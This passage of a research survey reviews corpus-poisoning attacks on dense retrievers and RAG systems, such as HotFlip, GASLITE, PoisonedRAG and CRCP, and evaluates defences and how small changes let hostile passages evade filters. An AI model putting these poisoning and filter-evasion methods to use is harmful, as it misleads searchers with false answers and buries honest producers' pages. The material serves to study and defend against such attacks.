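This cut the time for one 50-token document from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware. The table shows the success rates of 50 documents on Natural Questions.

| Retriever | Original study | Original program, rerun | Faster program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, further trained on MS MARCO | 80.9% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
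| ANCE | 34.3% | 34.5% | 43.4% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 28.3% | 24.4% | 31.5% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 18.8% | 7.0% | 12.0% |

The original findings mostly held up. The largest discrepancy was with the further-trained Contriever, where a single document succeeded for 0.5% of queries in the original study and 48.4% in the rerun. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the original figure. But the attack also succeeded far more often in the rerun with 50 documents, and on MS MARCO it reached 95% instead of 35%, so one mistyped number cannot explain the whole discrepancy.

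The hostile documents almost never worked on a retriever other than the one they targeted. Li and colleagues tried texts made for each of seven retrievers on the others, and most success rates were 0.0%. They suggest that HotFlip fits a text too closely to one model's token vectors. The attackers in *Order-Disorder* trained a copy of the target model. Using some other model instead takes much less work but is far less effective.

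Li and colleagues also report that HotFlip works less well against newer, more advanced retrievers. DPR is older than Contriever but resisted far better, so age alone doesn't explain the pattern. Vector length probably matters more. In an attack on ArguAna, a small collection of arguments, the hostile texts for Contriever had vectors about five times as long as those of ordinary passages (8.51 against 1.69). For Dragon+, a newer and more robust retriever that also uses the dot product, the hostile texts' vectors were only 8% longer.

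### Attacking without known queries

Privacy rules often prevent attackers from obtaining real queries, so Li and colleagues replaced the sample queries with clusters of passages from the corpus. Against Contriever, adding hostile documents equal to 0.01% of the corpus achieved a success rate of over 80% on two small collections. That amounts to one document in ArguAna and about six in FiQA, a set of financial questions and answers. The same attack had very little effect on DPR and Dragon+.

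Vec2Text is another way to turn a vector into text. A model guesses the text behind a vector, turns the guess into a vector, compares that with the original vector and corrects the guess, repeating the process over several rounds. This threatens privacy, because stored vectors can reveal the documents behind them. A poisoner can also use it to write a text for a chosen vector, such as the centre of a cluster. This avoids HotFlip's slow search, which took over two hours for 50 tokens in the tests of *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems* (2024).

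*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li and Lupart, 2025) builds on this idea. Its attack takes an existing document and writes a new one with nearly the same vector but different words, so that searches that would find the original also return nonsense. The attack works with one vector for each token instead of one for the whole document. A small model alters these vectors, and a second model turns them back into text. On unaltered documents, the second model recovers about 99% of the tokens.

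The first model learns from two losses. The distance loss is the average squared difference between the new vectors and the original ones. The word loss is higher the less likely the original words are to come back out. Training reduces

distance loss − min(word loss, 5)

so it keeps the vectors close while changing the words. If the distance loss is 0.2 and the word loss is 3, the total is −2.8. Raising the word loss to 5 lowers the total to −4.8, but raising it to 8 has no further effect, and only a smaller distance then helps. Without that limit, the two goals competed and training was unstable.

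Li and Lupart attacked SimLM, a BERT-based retriever, using up to 100 queries from each of six datasets. For each query, they made a hostile version of the top-ranked document, without showing the attack the query. The averages over the six datasets were:

| Measure | New attack | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile document in the top 10 | 42% | 60% |
| Hostile document in the top 50 | 67% | 67% |
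| Time per document | 117 seconds | 448 seconds |

HotFlip put more documents in the top ten than the new attack on every dataset, though Li and Lupart call the two attacks comparable. The new attack is faster, and its text is less garbled. On Natural Questions, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 231, compared with 8,022 for HotFlip. Its texts also transferred better to other models on most datasets.

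The paper also uses a looser definition of success, under which a hostile document only has to outrank the lowest-ranked relevant one. By this measure, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on the TREC Deep Learning 2019 queries, but those queries have 95 relevant passages on average, and adding random noise to the vectors succeeded 74% of the time. On Quora, which has 1.6 relevant questions per query, the attack succeeded 4% of the time.

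In a small trial, Li and Lupart then retrained SimLM with 7,000 of their hostile documents as examples of what not to retrieve. The attack's success rate fell by an average of 7.9% in relative terms, so a rate of 50% would fall to about 46%. Ordinary search quality did not suffer, and average nDCG@10 rose by 0.002. They tested the retrained model only against the attack that had supplied its training examples, so its resistance to other attacks may be even lower.

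### One subject and a message

Most attackers want more than to waste people's time with gibberish in the results. They want to spread a message or sell something, and Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, designed the GASLITE attack for this purpose. The hostile document starts with the attacker's message, which stays fixed, and ends with a string of words that moves the whole document's vector towards the centre of the target queries. Like HotFlip, GASLITE uses gradients, but it changes several tokens in each round, and it reached higher similarity in less time.

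Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish attackers by what they know about the queries. An attacker who knows the exact query can reliably rank first. One who wants to appear for every kind of query needs many documents because the queries are too varied. They consider it most realistic that the attacker targets one subject, such as a public figure, and has a sample of queries about it. In one such test, a single document reached the top ten for more than 65% of unseen queries on the subject. Across nine retrievers, adding documents equal to at most 0.0001% of the corpus, or about nine passages in MS MARCO, was enough to appear for most such queries.

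The nine retrievers varied widely in how vulnerable they were. Retrievers that use the dot product were more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity, and retrievers with crowded vectors were more vulnerable than those with vectors spread further apart, as the toy calculation suggests. Ben-Tov and Sharif also found Contriever unusually easy to attack. Many studies test only on Contriever, so their attack success rates probably overstate the danger to other systems.

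GASLITE needs the retriever's weights, but many search products run on freely available retrievers. MiniLM-L6, one of the tested models, had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025. An attacker who finds out which model such a product uses can download it and prepare the attack offline.

### Retrievers built on language models

Li and colleagues (2026) used the faster HotFlip program on retrievers that are mostly newer than those in the reproduction. The table shows how often at least one of 50 hostile documents reached the top 20. Contriever and BGE-M3 are BERT-style models, and the rest are built on large language models.

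| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the newer models resisted attack much better than Contriever, but the dataset mattered almost as much as the model. Linq looked safe on MS MARCO but failed on nearly half of HotpotQA's queries. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the smallest model to 11.0% for the largest. Hostile documents made for one of the eight retrievers succeeded against another less than 1% of the time, even when the second was Contriever.

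Nobody has explained why GTE resisted completely. Its training is not public, and Li and colleagues failed to reproduce its general stability by giving a small Qwen3 model the bidirectional attention that GTE uses. The zeros also come from a single attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) used their toolkit *TROPT* to compare how well 14 methods for finding such texts poisoned four retrievers, two of them from the Qwen3 family. The newer methods PAL and MAC did best. In a matching test on language models, the basic form of HotFlip came last, and the rankings from the two tests agreed closely. The program that Li and colleagues used is stronger than basic HotFlip because it checks its candidates on the retriever, but a better search could still raise the low figures in the table.

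### From the ranking to the answer

*PoisonedRAG* states two conditions that a hostile document must meet for an attack on a RAG system to succeed. The retrieval condition is that the document is among those the language model receives, and the generation condition is that the model then gives the attacker's answer.

PoisonedRAG builds each hostile document from two parts. The first attracts the retriever, and the second, a short passage written by a language model, supports the false answer. In the black-box version, the first part is the question itself, so the attacker needs no access to the retriever. The white-box version adjusts the first part with HotFlip. PoisonedRAG reached a 97% success rate on Natural Questions with five hostile documents per question. If the model reads only five documents, five hostile ones can leave no room for a correct source.

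*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) compared this attack with four others under stricter conditions. Each question had only one hostile document, and GPT-4 judged whether the answer endorsed the false claim. The retriever was Contriever, Llama 2 generated the answers, and the corpus held 361,000 passages for Natural Questions.

| Attack | Document in the top 10 | Answer contains the false claim | Answer endorses it | Perplexity |
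|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 72.3% | 51.2% | 38.4% | 847 |
| GASLITE | 76.8% | 58.7% | 44.1% | 39 |
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 413 |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2% | 78.4% | 62.8% | 156 |
| SilentRetrieval | 84.6% | 68.9% | 57.5% | 32 |

PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from the original 97% to 48.2%. Stricter scoring explains part of the drop, since the rate was 64.3% when any mention of the false answer counted as a success. The rest comes from other differences, including the number of hostile documents, the corpus and the made-up target answers.

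SilentRetrieval, Qian's own attack, starts with the passage that ranks first for the question. It adjusts the wording while keeping the text fluent, and a language model then adds a sentence with the false claim. When Qian added the sentence without first adjusting the passage, the document stayed in the top ten for only 38% of questions. The finished texts had a perplexity of 32, close to the 28 of ordinary passages. Human annotators flagged 15% of them as suspicious, compared with 7% of ordinary passages and 57% of PoisonedRAG's texts.

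The endorsement rates are probably too high for all five attacks. When Qian left the false claim out of SilentRetrieval's documents, 21% of answers still counted as endorsing it. Those documents could not have given the model the claim, so the scoring or the choice of target answers must have produced some of the successes.

Qian also tested larger corpora. As the corpus grew from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the share of questions with a hostile document in the top ten fell from 86% to 74%, and the endorsement rate fell from 60% to 42%. The endorsement rate may have fallen more because a larger corpus also gives the model more good passages to read. About 18% of failed attacks concerned well-established facts, such as the speed of light, on which the model ignored the hostile document and relied on its own knowledge.

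### What happens when the system splits documents

Most experiments pass whole retrieved documents to the language model. Many working systems split documents into chunks, then use a re-ranker to choose among the retrieved chunks. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests four attacks with and without these steps. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer on Natural Questions.

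| Attack | Retriever only | With splitting and re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| CRCP, their own attack | 92.8% | 92.2% |

Splitting a hostile document into pieces can separate the words that get it retrieved from the claim meant to steer the answer. Nie and colleagues measured how much of a document's similarity to the question remained in its most similar piece. For PoisonedRAG, the median was 32% with pieces of 128 characters (roughly 20 words) and about 71% with pieces of 512 characters, so larger pieces give much less protection.

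Re-ranking is unlikely to have caused the whole drop. PoisonedRAG's black-box documents begin with the question, which easily fooled two re-rankers in *Order-Disorder*. When Qian added a re-ranker without splitting the documents, the share of questions for which SilentRetrieval reached the top ten fell only from 85% to 73%, and its endorsement rate only from 58% to 47%. When Qian included a re-ranker of the same kind in the attack's design, the top-ten share recovered to 79%.

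CRCP builds each hostile document so that every part mentions the subject, gives the false answer and makes sense alone, which lets the attack work even after the document is split. It tests the text against many ways of splitting it and against a freely available re-ranker, so it does not need the target's own models or settings. The success rate fell from 92% to 43% when the pieces did not have to be coherent, to 56% without the re-ranker's scores, and to 14% when CRCP considered only the retriever. Smaller pieces made the attack harder, but it still succeeded at least 70% of the time with pieces of 128 characters.

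Splitting and re-ranking therefore stop attackers who haven't planned for them, but make some extra work for an informed attacker. An attacker who suspects that a system splits long documents could also write short ones.

### Commercial embedding services

Two studies from 2026 found that the private models of companies such as OpenAI and Cohere, which sell only the vectors, are not safe from outsiders, despite the near-zero transfer rates for HotFlip.

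Qian wrote hostile documents using Contriever, then rebuilt the search index with other models. The documents still reached the top ten for 65% of questions with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and 57% with Cohere's embed-v3, compared with 85% on Contriever. The endorsement rates were 40% with OpenAI's model and 35% with Cohere's. SilentRetrieval's texts probably transfer better than HotFlip's because they are readable passages about the question, which any good retriever should rank fairly high. They also target one known question each, which is easier than appearing for a cluster of unseen ones.

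In the *TROPT* study, Ben-Tov and Sharif directly attacked OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a service that returns a vector for any text a customer sends. The attack makes random changes to a text and keeps those that bring its vector closer to the centre of the target queries, so it needs no gradients. They used 61 queries about Harry Potter to craft ten passages, which they added to the 8.8 million in MS MARCO. They ran the same test on E5, an open model, using GASLITE. At least one of the ten passages reached the top ten results for 72% of 62 unseen queries with OpenAI's model and 76% with E5. This was a small demonstration on one subject, but it shows that keeping a model's weights secret does not protect it if anyone can buy its vectors.

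### Comparing the figures

The table sets the main success rates beside the conditions behind them. NQ stands for Natural Questions.

| Study and target | Attacker's access | Added documents (share of corpus) | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues: Contriever, NQ | Weights, sample queries | 50 (0.002%) | Top 20, unseen query | 99% |
| Li and colleagues: Qwen3, NQ | Weights, sample queries | 50 (0.002%) | Top 20, unseen query | 5% |
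| Li and colleagues: texts made for a different retriever, NQ | Another model's weights, sample queries | 10 or 50 (up to 0.002%) | Top 20, unseen query | Mostly 0% |
| Li and Lupart: SimLM, NQ | Weights, one document per query | Up to 100 (0.004%) | Top 10, query that led to the document | 49% |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif: OpenAI and E5, MS MARCO | Vectors (OpenAI) or weights (E5), sample queries | 10 (0.0001%) | Top 10, unseen query on one subject | 72–76% |
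| *PoisonedRAG*, NQ | The question | 5 per question | Answer contains the false claim | 97% |
| Qian: PoisonedRAG, NQ | The question | 1 per question (0.96% in all) | Answer endorses the false claim | 48% |
| Qian: SilentRetrieval on Cohere, NQ | Another model's weights, the question | 1 per question (0.96% in all) | Answer endorses the false claim | 35% |
| Nie and colleagues: PoisonedRAG with splitting and re-ranking, NQ | The question | – | Answer matches the false claim | 13% |
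| Nie and colleagues: CRCP with splitting and re-ranking, NQ | Similar open models, the question | – | Answer matches the false claim | 92% |

Even the shares of poisoned documents are hard to compare, and the number of documents per question or subject is a better measure of the attacker's effort. Qian's share is 0.96%, against 0.0001% in the Harry Potter test, but it consists of 3,452 documents for 3,452 separate questions. Someone who wants to falsify the answer to one question needs one document, whatever the size of the corpus.

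All these experiments also put the hostile documents straight into the index. A web search engine first has to find a page and may reject it as spam, which seems likely for a page full of HotFlip's gibberish. A company's internal search may index whatever an employee or customer uploads, so the laboratory figures are probably closer to the real risk for internal search than for web search.

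## How well defences hold up in tests

A search system can reject a hostile document before indexing it, check it when the retriever finds it, or limit its influence on the answer. Developers can also train the ranker on attacks. Most of these defences did well in the papers that introduced them, but they often did worse when other researchers tested them or when attackers changed their attacks slightly. Many evaluations also didn't measure how many honest documents the defence rejects.

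### Filtering by perplexity

A perplexity filter looks for text that people are unlikely to write. A language model reads the document and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity is

exp( −average of log(probability of each token) )

The perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1, and 100 if half have a probability of 0.1 and half 0.001. The calculation doesn't use a query, so a system can run it once per document, before indexing. The operator usually sets the cut-off using legitimate documents, for example so that 99% of them pass.

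Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, altered irrelevant documents so that a retriever would find them, then measured their perplexity with GPT-2. On Natural Questions, unaltered documents had a perplexity of 143. HotFlip raised this to 989 when the target retriever was Contriever and to 5,726 when the target was ANCE. Adding the query to the document lowered perplexity from 143 to 119, and having a language model rewrite the document lowered it to 74. A filter that rejects high-perplexity text cannot catch altered documents whose perplexity is lower than that of unaltered ones.

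*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tested a GPT-2 perplexity filter on retrieved documents. The filter missed all of PoisonedRAG's original hostile passages on Natural Questions, but only 6% of those in a medical corpus. The medical passages came from the paper's own text generator, which produced wording to which GPT-2 assigned a low probability. The filter's success therefore depended on how the attacker wrote. Perplexity filters can stop HotFlip's gibberish, but an attacker with a language model can easily write more natural text.

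### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked documents to the ranker's training data. It often makes ordinary search worse, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, explain the trade-off by splitting the ranking error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of documents that a model ranks wrongly without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it ranks correctly but that an attacker could move by swapping words for synonyms. The robust error is the sum of the two. If a model ranks 20 of 100 documents wrongly and an attacker could move another 30, its robust error is 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50. If adversarial training then cuts the boundary error to 0.10 but raises the natural error to 0.25, the robust error falls to 0.35, but ordinary searchers get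 worse results.

The formula does not make this trade-off inevitable, because training could reduce both parts. Liu and colleagues prove that the boundary error is at most the share of documents whose rank an allowed edit could change. Reducing that share does not require knowing the correct ranks, so the model can learn from documents that nobody has judged for relevance. Their method, PIAT, minimises

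λ × ranking loss on judged documents + (1 − λ) × difference between the rankings before and after an attack

They set λ to 0.5. A much higher value weakened the defence and barely improved ordinary search, while a much lower one harmed ordinary search and barely strengthened the defence.

One test of a BERT re-ranker used 1,000 MS MARCO queries and attacked nine passages per query with the method from *PRADA*. An attack succeeded if the passage rose in the ranking.

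| Training | MRR@10, no attack | MRR@10, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92% |
| Random synonyms added | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55% |
| PIAT, best version against attacks | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36% |

PIAT improved both scores, but more than a third of the attacks still succeeded. The training and the test also used the same kind of attack, so these results are weak evidence of how well PIAT would resist attacks that add whole sentences. Liu and colleagues leave unseen attacks to future work. They also note that producing the training examples can take a long time. They attacked ten passages for each of 100,000 training queries.

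### Splitting and masking documents

RAGPart is one of two defences that Pathmanathan and colleagues propose for dense retrievers. It relies on a piece of a legitimate document usually having a vector similar to that of the whole. It splits each document into, for example, five pieces, turns each piece into a vector, and averages the vectors in every combination of three, which gives ten versions of the index. The system searches all ten and keeps the documents that appear most often.

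Suppose every piece of an honest document has a similarity of 0.5 with the query, measured by dot product. A hostile document has one piece at 0.9 and four at 0.1. The hostile piece is in six of the ten three-piece combinations, and each of those has a similarity of (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.37. The honest document scores 0.5 in every combination, so it wins all ten. But if the attacker raises three pieces to 0.9, the hostile document wins in seven combinations.

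RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs, then hides a few tokens at a time and measures how far each document's similarity to the query falls. If the fall reaches a threshold δ, it removes those tokens. It then ranks the documents again. With δ at 0.05, for example, it would remove a phrase if hiding it lowered the similarity from 0.80 to 0.55. It can also remove the words that make a legitimate document a good match, because hiding them lowers the similarity too.

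The table gives results on Natural Questions against the strongest attack in the study, in which a trained language model rewrites an irrelevant document to suit the query. An attack succeeds if the search retrieves a hostile document. The last three columns show how often an ordinary search found at least one relevant document.

| Retriever | Attack success, undefended | With RAGPart | With RAGMask | Relevant document found, undefended | With RAGPart | With RAGMask |
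|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 91% | 6% | 8% | 78% | 54% | 69% |
| ANCE | 79% | 3% | 8% | 55% | 18% | 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 81% | 7% | 4% | 94% | 76% | 80% |
| GTE Large | 70% | 5% | 7% | 69% | 49% | 59% |

With ANCE, RAGPart loses two thirds of the successful ordinary searches, although the paper calls the loss in ordinary search minimal. RAGMask appears to lose fewer, but it hid only one token at a time in ordinary searches, compared with ten in the attack tests.

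A smaller test on FiQA, a collection of financial questions, used matching settings. Without a defence, 74% of searches found a relevant document. Hiding ten tokens at a time with δ at 0.01 reduced this to 66% and left attack success at 7%. Raising δ to 0.05 restored the search figure to 73%, but 28% of attacks then succeeded. Hiding 25 tokens at a time was a better compromise, with 71% of searches finding a relevant document and 9% of attacks succeeding. The reported attack success without a defence is 95%. However, with δ at 0.5, attack success was 57% for every mask length and ordinary search was unchanged, so RAGMask was probably removing nothing. Attack success without a defence may therefore be closer to 57% in this test.

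Both checks look for irrelevant documents that an attacker has made retrievable. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the checks cannot stop a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin, because it is relevant to a question about France's capital.

### Testing whether a match is stable

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, leave the documents intact and test how steadily each one matches the query. Their system scores a document 20 times, each time hiding random words and switching off random parts of the retriever. It also calculates a gradient each time, here for small changes to one layer of the retriever. If a document matches the query because of a few specially chosen words, hiding them should change the gradient sharply. The system measures agreement between the runs as

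length of the average gradient / √(average squared length)

Two identical gradients have an agreement of 1. The gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an average of (0.5, 0.5), so their agreement is 0.71. The penalty is −log(agreement), which is 0 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. A second penalty depends on how far the least stable runs differ from the average. The system subtracts both penalties from the document's similarity score, with more weight for documents that scored high.

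Yin and colleagues tested three attacks on RAG, using a model to judge whether they succeeded. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 91% of the time on HotpotQA, 76% on Natural Questions and 89% on MS MARCO. With the ProGRank defence, the success rate was zero on all three datasets. On HotpotQA, ProGRank raised the share of correct answers under attack from 1% to 39%.

Without an attack, the defence's effect on accuracy varied by dataset. On HotpotQA, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.440 to 0.304. On MS MARCO, a similar score fell from 0.235 to 0.202, while exact matches on Natural Questions rose from 17.5% to 22.5%. Each dataset had only 100 queries with 50 honest passages per query, so competition from honest passages was far weaker than in a corpus of millions. The defence also took 4.7 seconds per query. Yin and colleagues suggest running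 it only on a short list from the first stage, but they have yet to test this at scale.

### Answering from passages kept apart

RobustRAG, described in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), limits the harm each hostile passage can do once it reaches the language model. The model answers from each passage, or small group of passages, separately, so a hostile passage can corrupt only its own group's answer.

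The system must combine answers that may use different words, such as "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer, so repeating a false name a hundred times in one passage adds at most one to its count. It discards rare keywords, and the model writes a final answer from the rest without rereading the passages. The other version combines the separate groups' probabilities for each possible next token. Each probability is at most 1, which limits any one group's influence.

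RobustRAG reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG and of instructions hidden in passages from over 90% to about 10%. Without an attack, it correctly answered 71% of the questions in RealtimeQA, a set about current events, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG.

Dahal and Xiong found the defence less effective when they adapted its keyword version to a system that reads five passages. With one hostile passage per question, the number of Natural Questions answers that endorsed the false claim fell from 42 to 20 out of 100. On HotpotQA, the attacker's phrase appeared in 60 answers both with and without the defence, which removed it from 15 answers and introduced it into 15 others. HotpotQA questions often need facts from two passages, so answering from each passage separately may not suit them. With five hostile passages per question, enough to fill all five places, answers endorsed the false claim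 in 57% of the clear-cut cases on Natural Questions and 71% on HotpotQA.

The defence also made some answers worse in ordinary use. In 200 Natural Questions searches without an attack, the undefended system gave 92 answers that the judging model marked correct. With the keyword defence, 56 of these stayed correct, 17 became wrong, and the judging model's results for the other 19 were inconclusive. Running the language model for every group also takes more computation, which Pathmanathan and colleagues consider impractical for many real systems.

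In Dahal and Xiong's tests, simply telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence made it endorse the false claim more often than using no defence. Endorsements rose from 35 to 61 out of 100 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate, unlike a test, covers every attack within a stated limit. In *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) certify that an attacker cannot move a document into the top K by replacing any of its words with listed synonyms.

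Checking every combination of synonyms would take too long. Their method, CertDR, instead makes many copies of each document with randomly chosen synonyms and averages the ranker's scores. If an attacker changes "big" to "large", the random copies change only slightly, because the two words share most of their possible replacements. The average score can therefore rise by at most

1 − (the overlaps of all the replaceable words, multiplied together)

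where a word's overlap is the smallest share of replacements that it has in common with any of its synonyms. If a document has two replaceable words with an overlap of 0.9 each, its score can rise by at most 1 − 0.81, or 0.19. Suppose the document in place K scores 0.80 and the next one scores 0.55. The lower document can reach at most 0.74, so it cannot enter the top K. With three such words it could rise by 0.27, to 0.82, and the certificate would fail.

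In a test on 200 MS MARCO queries with full documents, CertDR certified the top result for 15.5% of queries and the top ten for 3%. It also lowered the BERT ranker's MRR@10 from 0.443 to 0.364. The certificates are statistical, because the method estimates each average from 1,000 random copies and accepts a certificate only with at least 95% confidence.

Wu and colleagues then attacked the lists that had a certificate and found that 40% of the attacked documents still rose. This is consistent with the guarantee, which only keeps documents out of the top ten, so a document can still climb from 60th to 35th place. Only six lists had a certificate (3% of 200 queries), so the 40% comes from a very small sample. The certificate also doesn't cover attacks that add a sentence or put the query at the top of the page.

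RobustRAG's certificate covers hostile passages with any content, as long as there are not too many of them. In a simple vote, for example, the model might answer separately from each of ten passages, with eight answers supporting the truth and two supporting the attacker's claim. Each passage the attacker replaces can move one vote from the truth to the false claim.

| Passages replaced | Votes for the truth | Votes for the attacker |
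|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

The true answer still wins after any two passages are replaced, but replacing three can produce a tie, so the certificate covers two replacements. If only three passages contained the answer and the other seven gave no usable answer, one replacement would leave the vote at 2 to 1, and a second could reverse it. The guarantee is therefore strongest for questions that many independent pages answer, and weak for rare subjects with only one good source.

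RobustRAG counts keywords or combines probabilities instead of taking this simple vote, but it uses the same kind of limit. On RealtimeQA, it certified a correct answer for 38% of questions. Attacks on the other 62% might still fail, but this isn't guaranteed. Xiang and colleagues mainly consider one hostile passage among ten. They argue that an attacker is unlikely to control all the top-ranked sites on the web. That argument is weaker for a company's internal search if one person can upload many documents.

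### Attackers who know the defence

Xiang and colleagues point out that stronger attacks have repeatedly overturned claims of robustness, because the original tests used weak attacks. In a fair test, the attacker knows how the defence works and tries to get around it.

Yin and colleagues tested ProGRank against attacks designed to evade it. Judged attack success rose from zero to 1.6% on HotpotQA, 3.4% on Natural Questions and 1.9% on MS MARCO. This is stronger evidence than a test with old attacks alone, although another method of evasion could succeed more often.

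RAGDefender relies on hostile passages about the same false claim resembling each other. It groups similar passages and removes the suspicious group. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports 18% attack success on Natural Questions with ten hostile passages for every honest one, compared with 99% without a defence. In a separate test with two hostile passages for every honest one, the attacker made the passages less alike by changing their wording and sentence structure. RAGDefender still did better than other defences, which the paper attributes to the key terms that hostile passages must share.

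Pathmanathan and colleagues did not test an attack designed against RAGPart. They argue that one would be difficult because the hostile vectors would have to be unusually long. But an attacker could spread the manipulation over every piece of the document, as in the example with three hostile pieces. Nie and colleagues' attack, CRCP, already writes documents in which every part is on topic and gives the false answer, so it would be a good test.

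Kumar and Sahaym attacked a filter they had trained themselves. The attacker learned only whether each document got through and could try up to 500 versions of it. After the attacker removed obvious clues and replaced words, 97.7% of the hostile documents passed. Kumar and Sahaym conclude that their filter is not a usable defence, even though it had missed almost nothing in ordinary tests.

### Small changes that defeat a filter

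Kumar and Sahaym also tested seven published filters on the same retrieved documents. They suspected that many filters detect the way researchers build hostile documents, not the deception itself. When they deleted only the question that PoisonedRAG puts in front of every hostile passage, the retriever still found 93% of the passages, but several filters missed far more of them than before.

| Filter | What it checks | Hostile passages missed, original | Missed without the question | Honest documents rejected |
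|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Improbable text | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| RAGuard | Uneven perplexity, similarity to the query | 19% | 76% | 9.8% |
| DRS | Unusual directions in the vectors | 85% | 93% | 10.3% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Groups of similar passages | 0% | 7% | 24.4% |
| RAGDefender | Groups of similar passages | 5% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Duplicate detection | Near-identical passages | 68% | 99% | 3.9% |
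| Consistency check | Contradictions between passages | 94% | 87% | 42.0% |

The missed passages are from Natural Questions, and the last column averages over four corpora (general, medical, financial and legal). This RAGuard is a filter by Cheng and colleagues, not the 2026 system of the same name whose success rates appeared earlier.

TrustRAG's first stage and RAGDefender performed best when the question was missing. On medical questions, however, the hostile passages were shorter than the honest ones, and padding the hostile ones to an ordinary length with shuffled words raised the share that TrustRAG missed from zero to 83%.

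Each corpus supplied only 40 test questions, and Kumar and Sahaym reimplemented some of the filters, but they also ran the original TrustRAG and RAGDefender programs on PoisonedRAG's passages. With ten passages per question, TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the hostile passages when they included the question and 98% when they didn't. RAGDefender removed 88% and 83%. With five passages, leaving out the question lowered TrustRAG's share from 99% to 85% and RAGDefender's from 71% to 60%. Kumar and Sahaym also cite the RSB benchmark, which ran 13 attacks against seven defences and found that content detectors had "negligible impact" on optimised attacks.

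The number of hostile passages matters too. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for unusual gaps between retrieval scores and makes the system decline to answer when it finds one. They set it to raise a false alarm on about 1% of ordinary searches. On HotpotQA with one hostile passage per question, it stopped 59 of 60 answers containing the false claim. With five, it stopped none of 96. A single hostile passage's score stands out from those of four legitimate passages, but five hostile passages have similar scores, so there is no unusual gap to detect.

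*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) argues that correctly built RAG systems are much more robust than claims about single-passage attacks suggest. In Dahal and Xiong's undefended system, however, one hostile passage per question raised the share of HotpotQA answers containing the attacker's phrase from 17% to 60%. With a much larger language model, the share rose almost as high, from 8% to 57%.

### When filters reject honest documents

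Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published defence evaluations and found that 12 did not report how often the defence rejected honest documents at the setting it used. A low attack success rate means little without that figure, since a filter could stop every attack by rejecting every document.

In tests, the share of honest passages wrongly rejected varied with the subject as well as the filter. TrustRAG's first stage rejected 1.4% of honest medical passages but 66.5% of honest financial ones, and 24% on average. When a filter removes honest passages that the language model should have read, searchers may get a worse answer, and the producers of those passages lose exposure.

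Even with a low false-positive rate, a filter that runs before indexing can reject more honest documents than hostile ones, because honest documents are usually far more common. For example, if a corpus of a million documents contains 100 hostile ones, a filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly rejects 1% of the honest documents will remove about 10,000 honest documents. Human reviewers could restore these, but they would have to read more than 100 rejected documents for every hostile one they found.

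Some legitimate pages look like attacks. For example, a help page often repeats a customer's question in its heading to make the answer easier to find. Kumar and Sahaym tried a very simple detector that flags documents for repeating the question's words. It caught 99% of the malicious financial passages but rejected 30% of the legitimate ones.

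## Measuring how rankings share attention among producers

When a filter rejects an honest page or an attack pushes it down the results, its producer suffers the same kind of harm, because fewer people see the page. For a document at rank j, the usual estimate of its exposure, or expected attention, is

exposure = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

which is also the weight nDCG gives to each place: 1 for first, 0.63 for second, 0.50 for third and 0.29 for tenth.

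### What a hostile document takes

Suppose two legitimate pages are almost equally relevant and rank first and second. The first already gets about 1.6 times as much exposure as the second. An adversarial page then takes first place.

| Page | Exposure before | Exposure after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First honest page | 1.00 | 0.63 | 37% |
| Second honest page | 0.63 | 0.50 | 21% |
| Hostile page | – | 1.00 | – |

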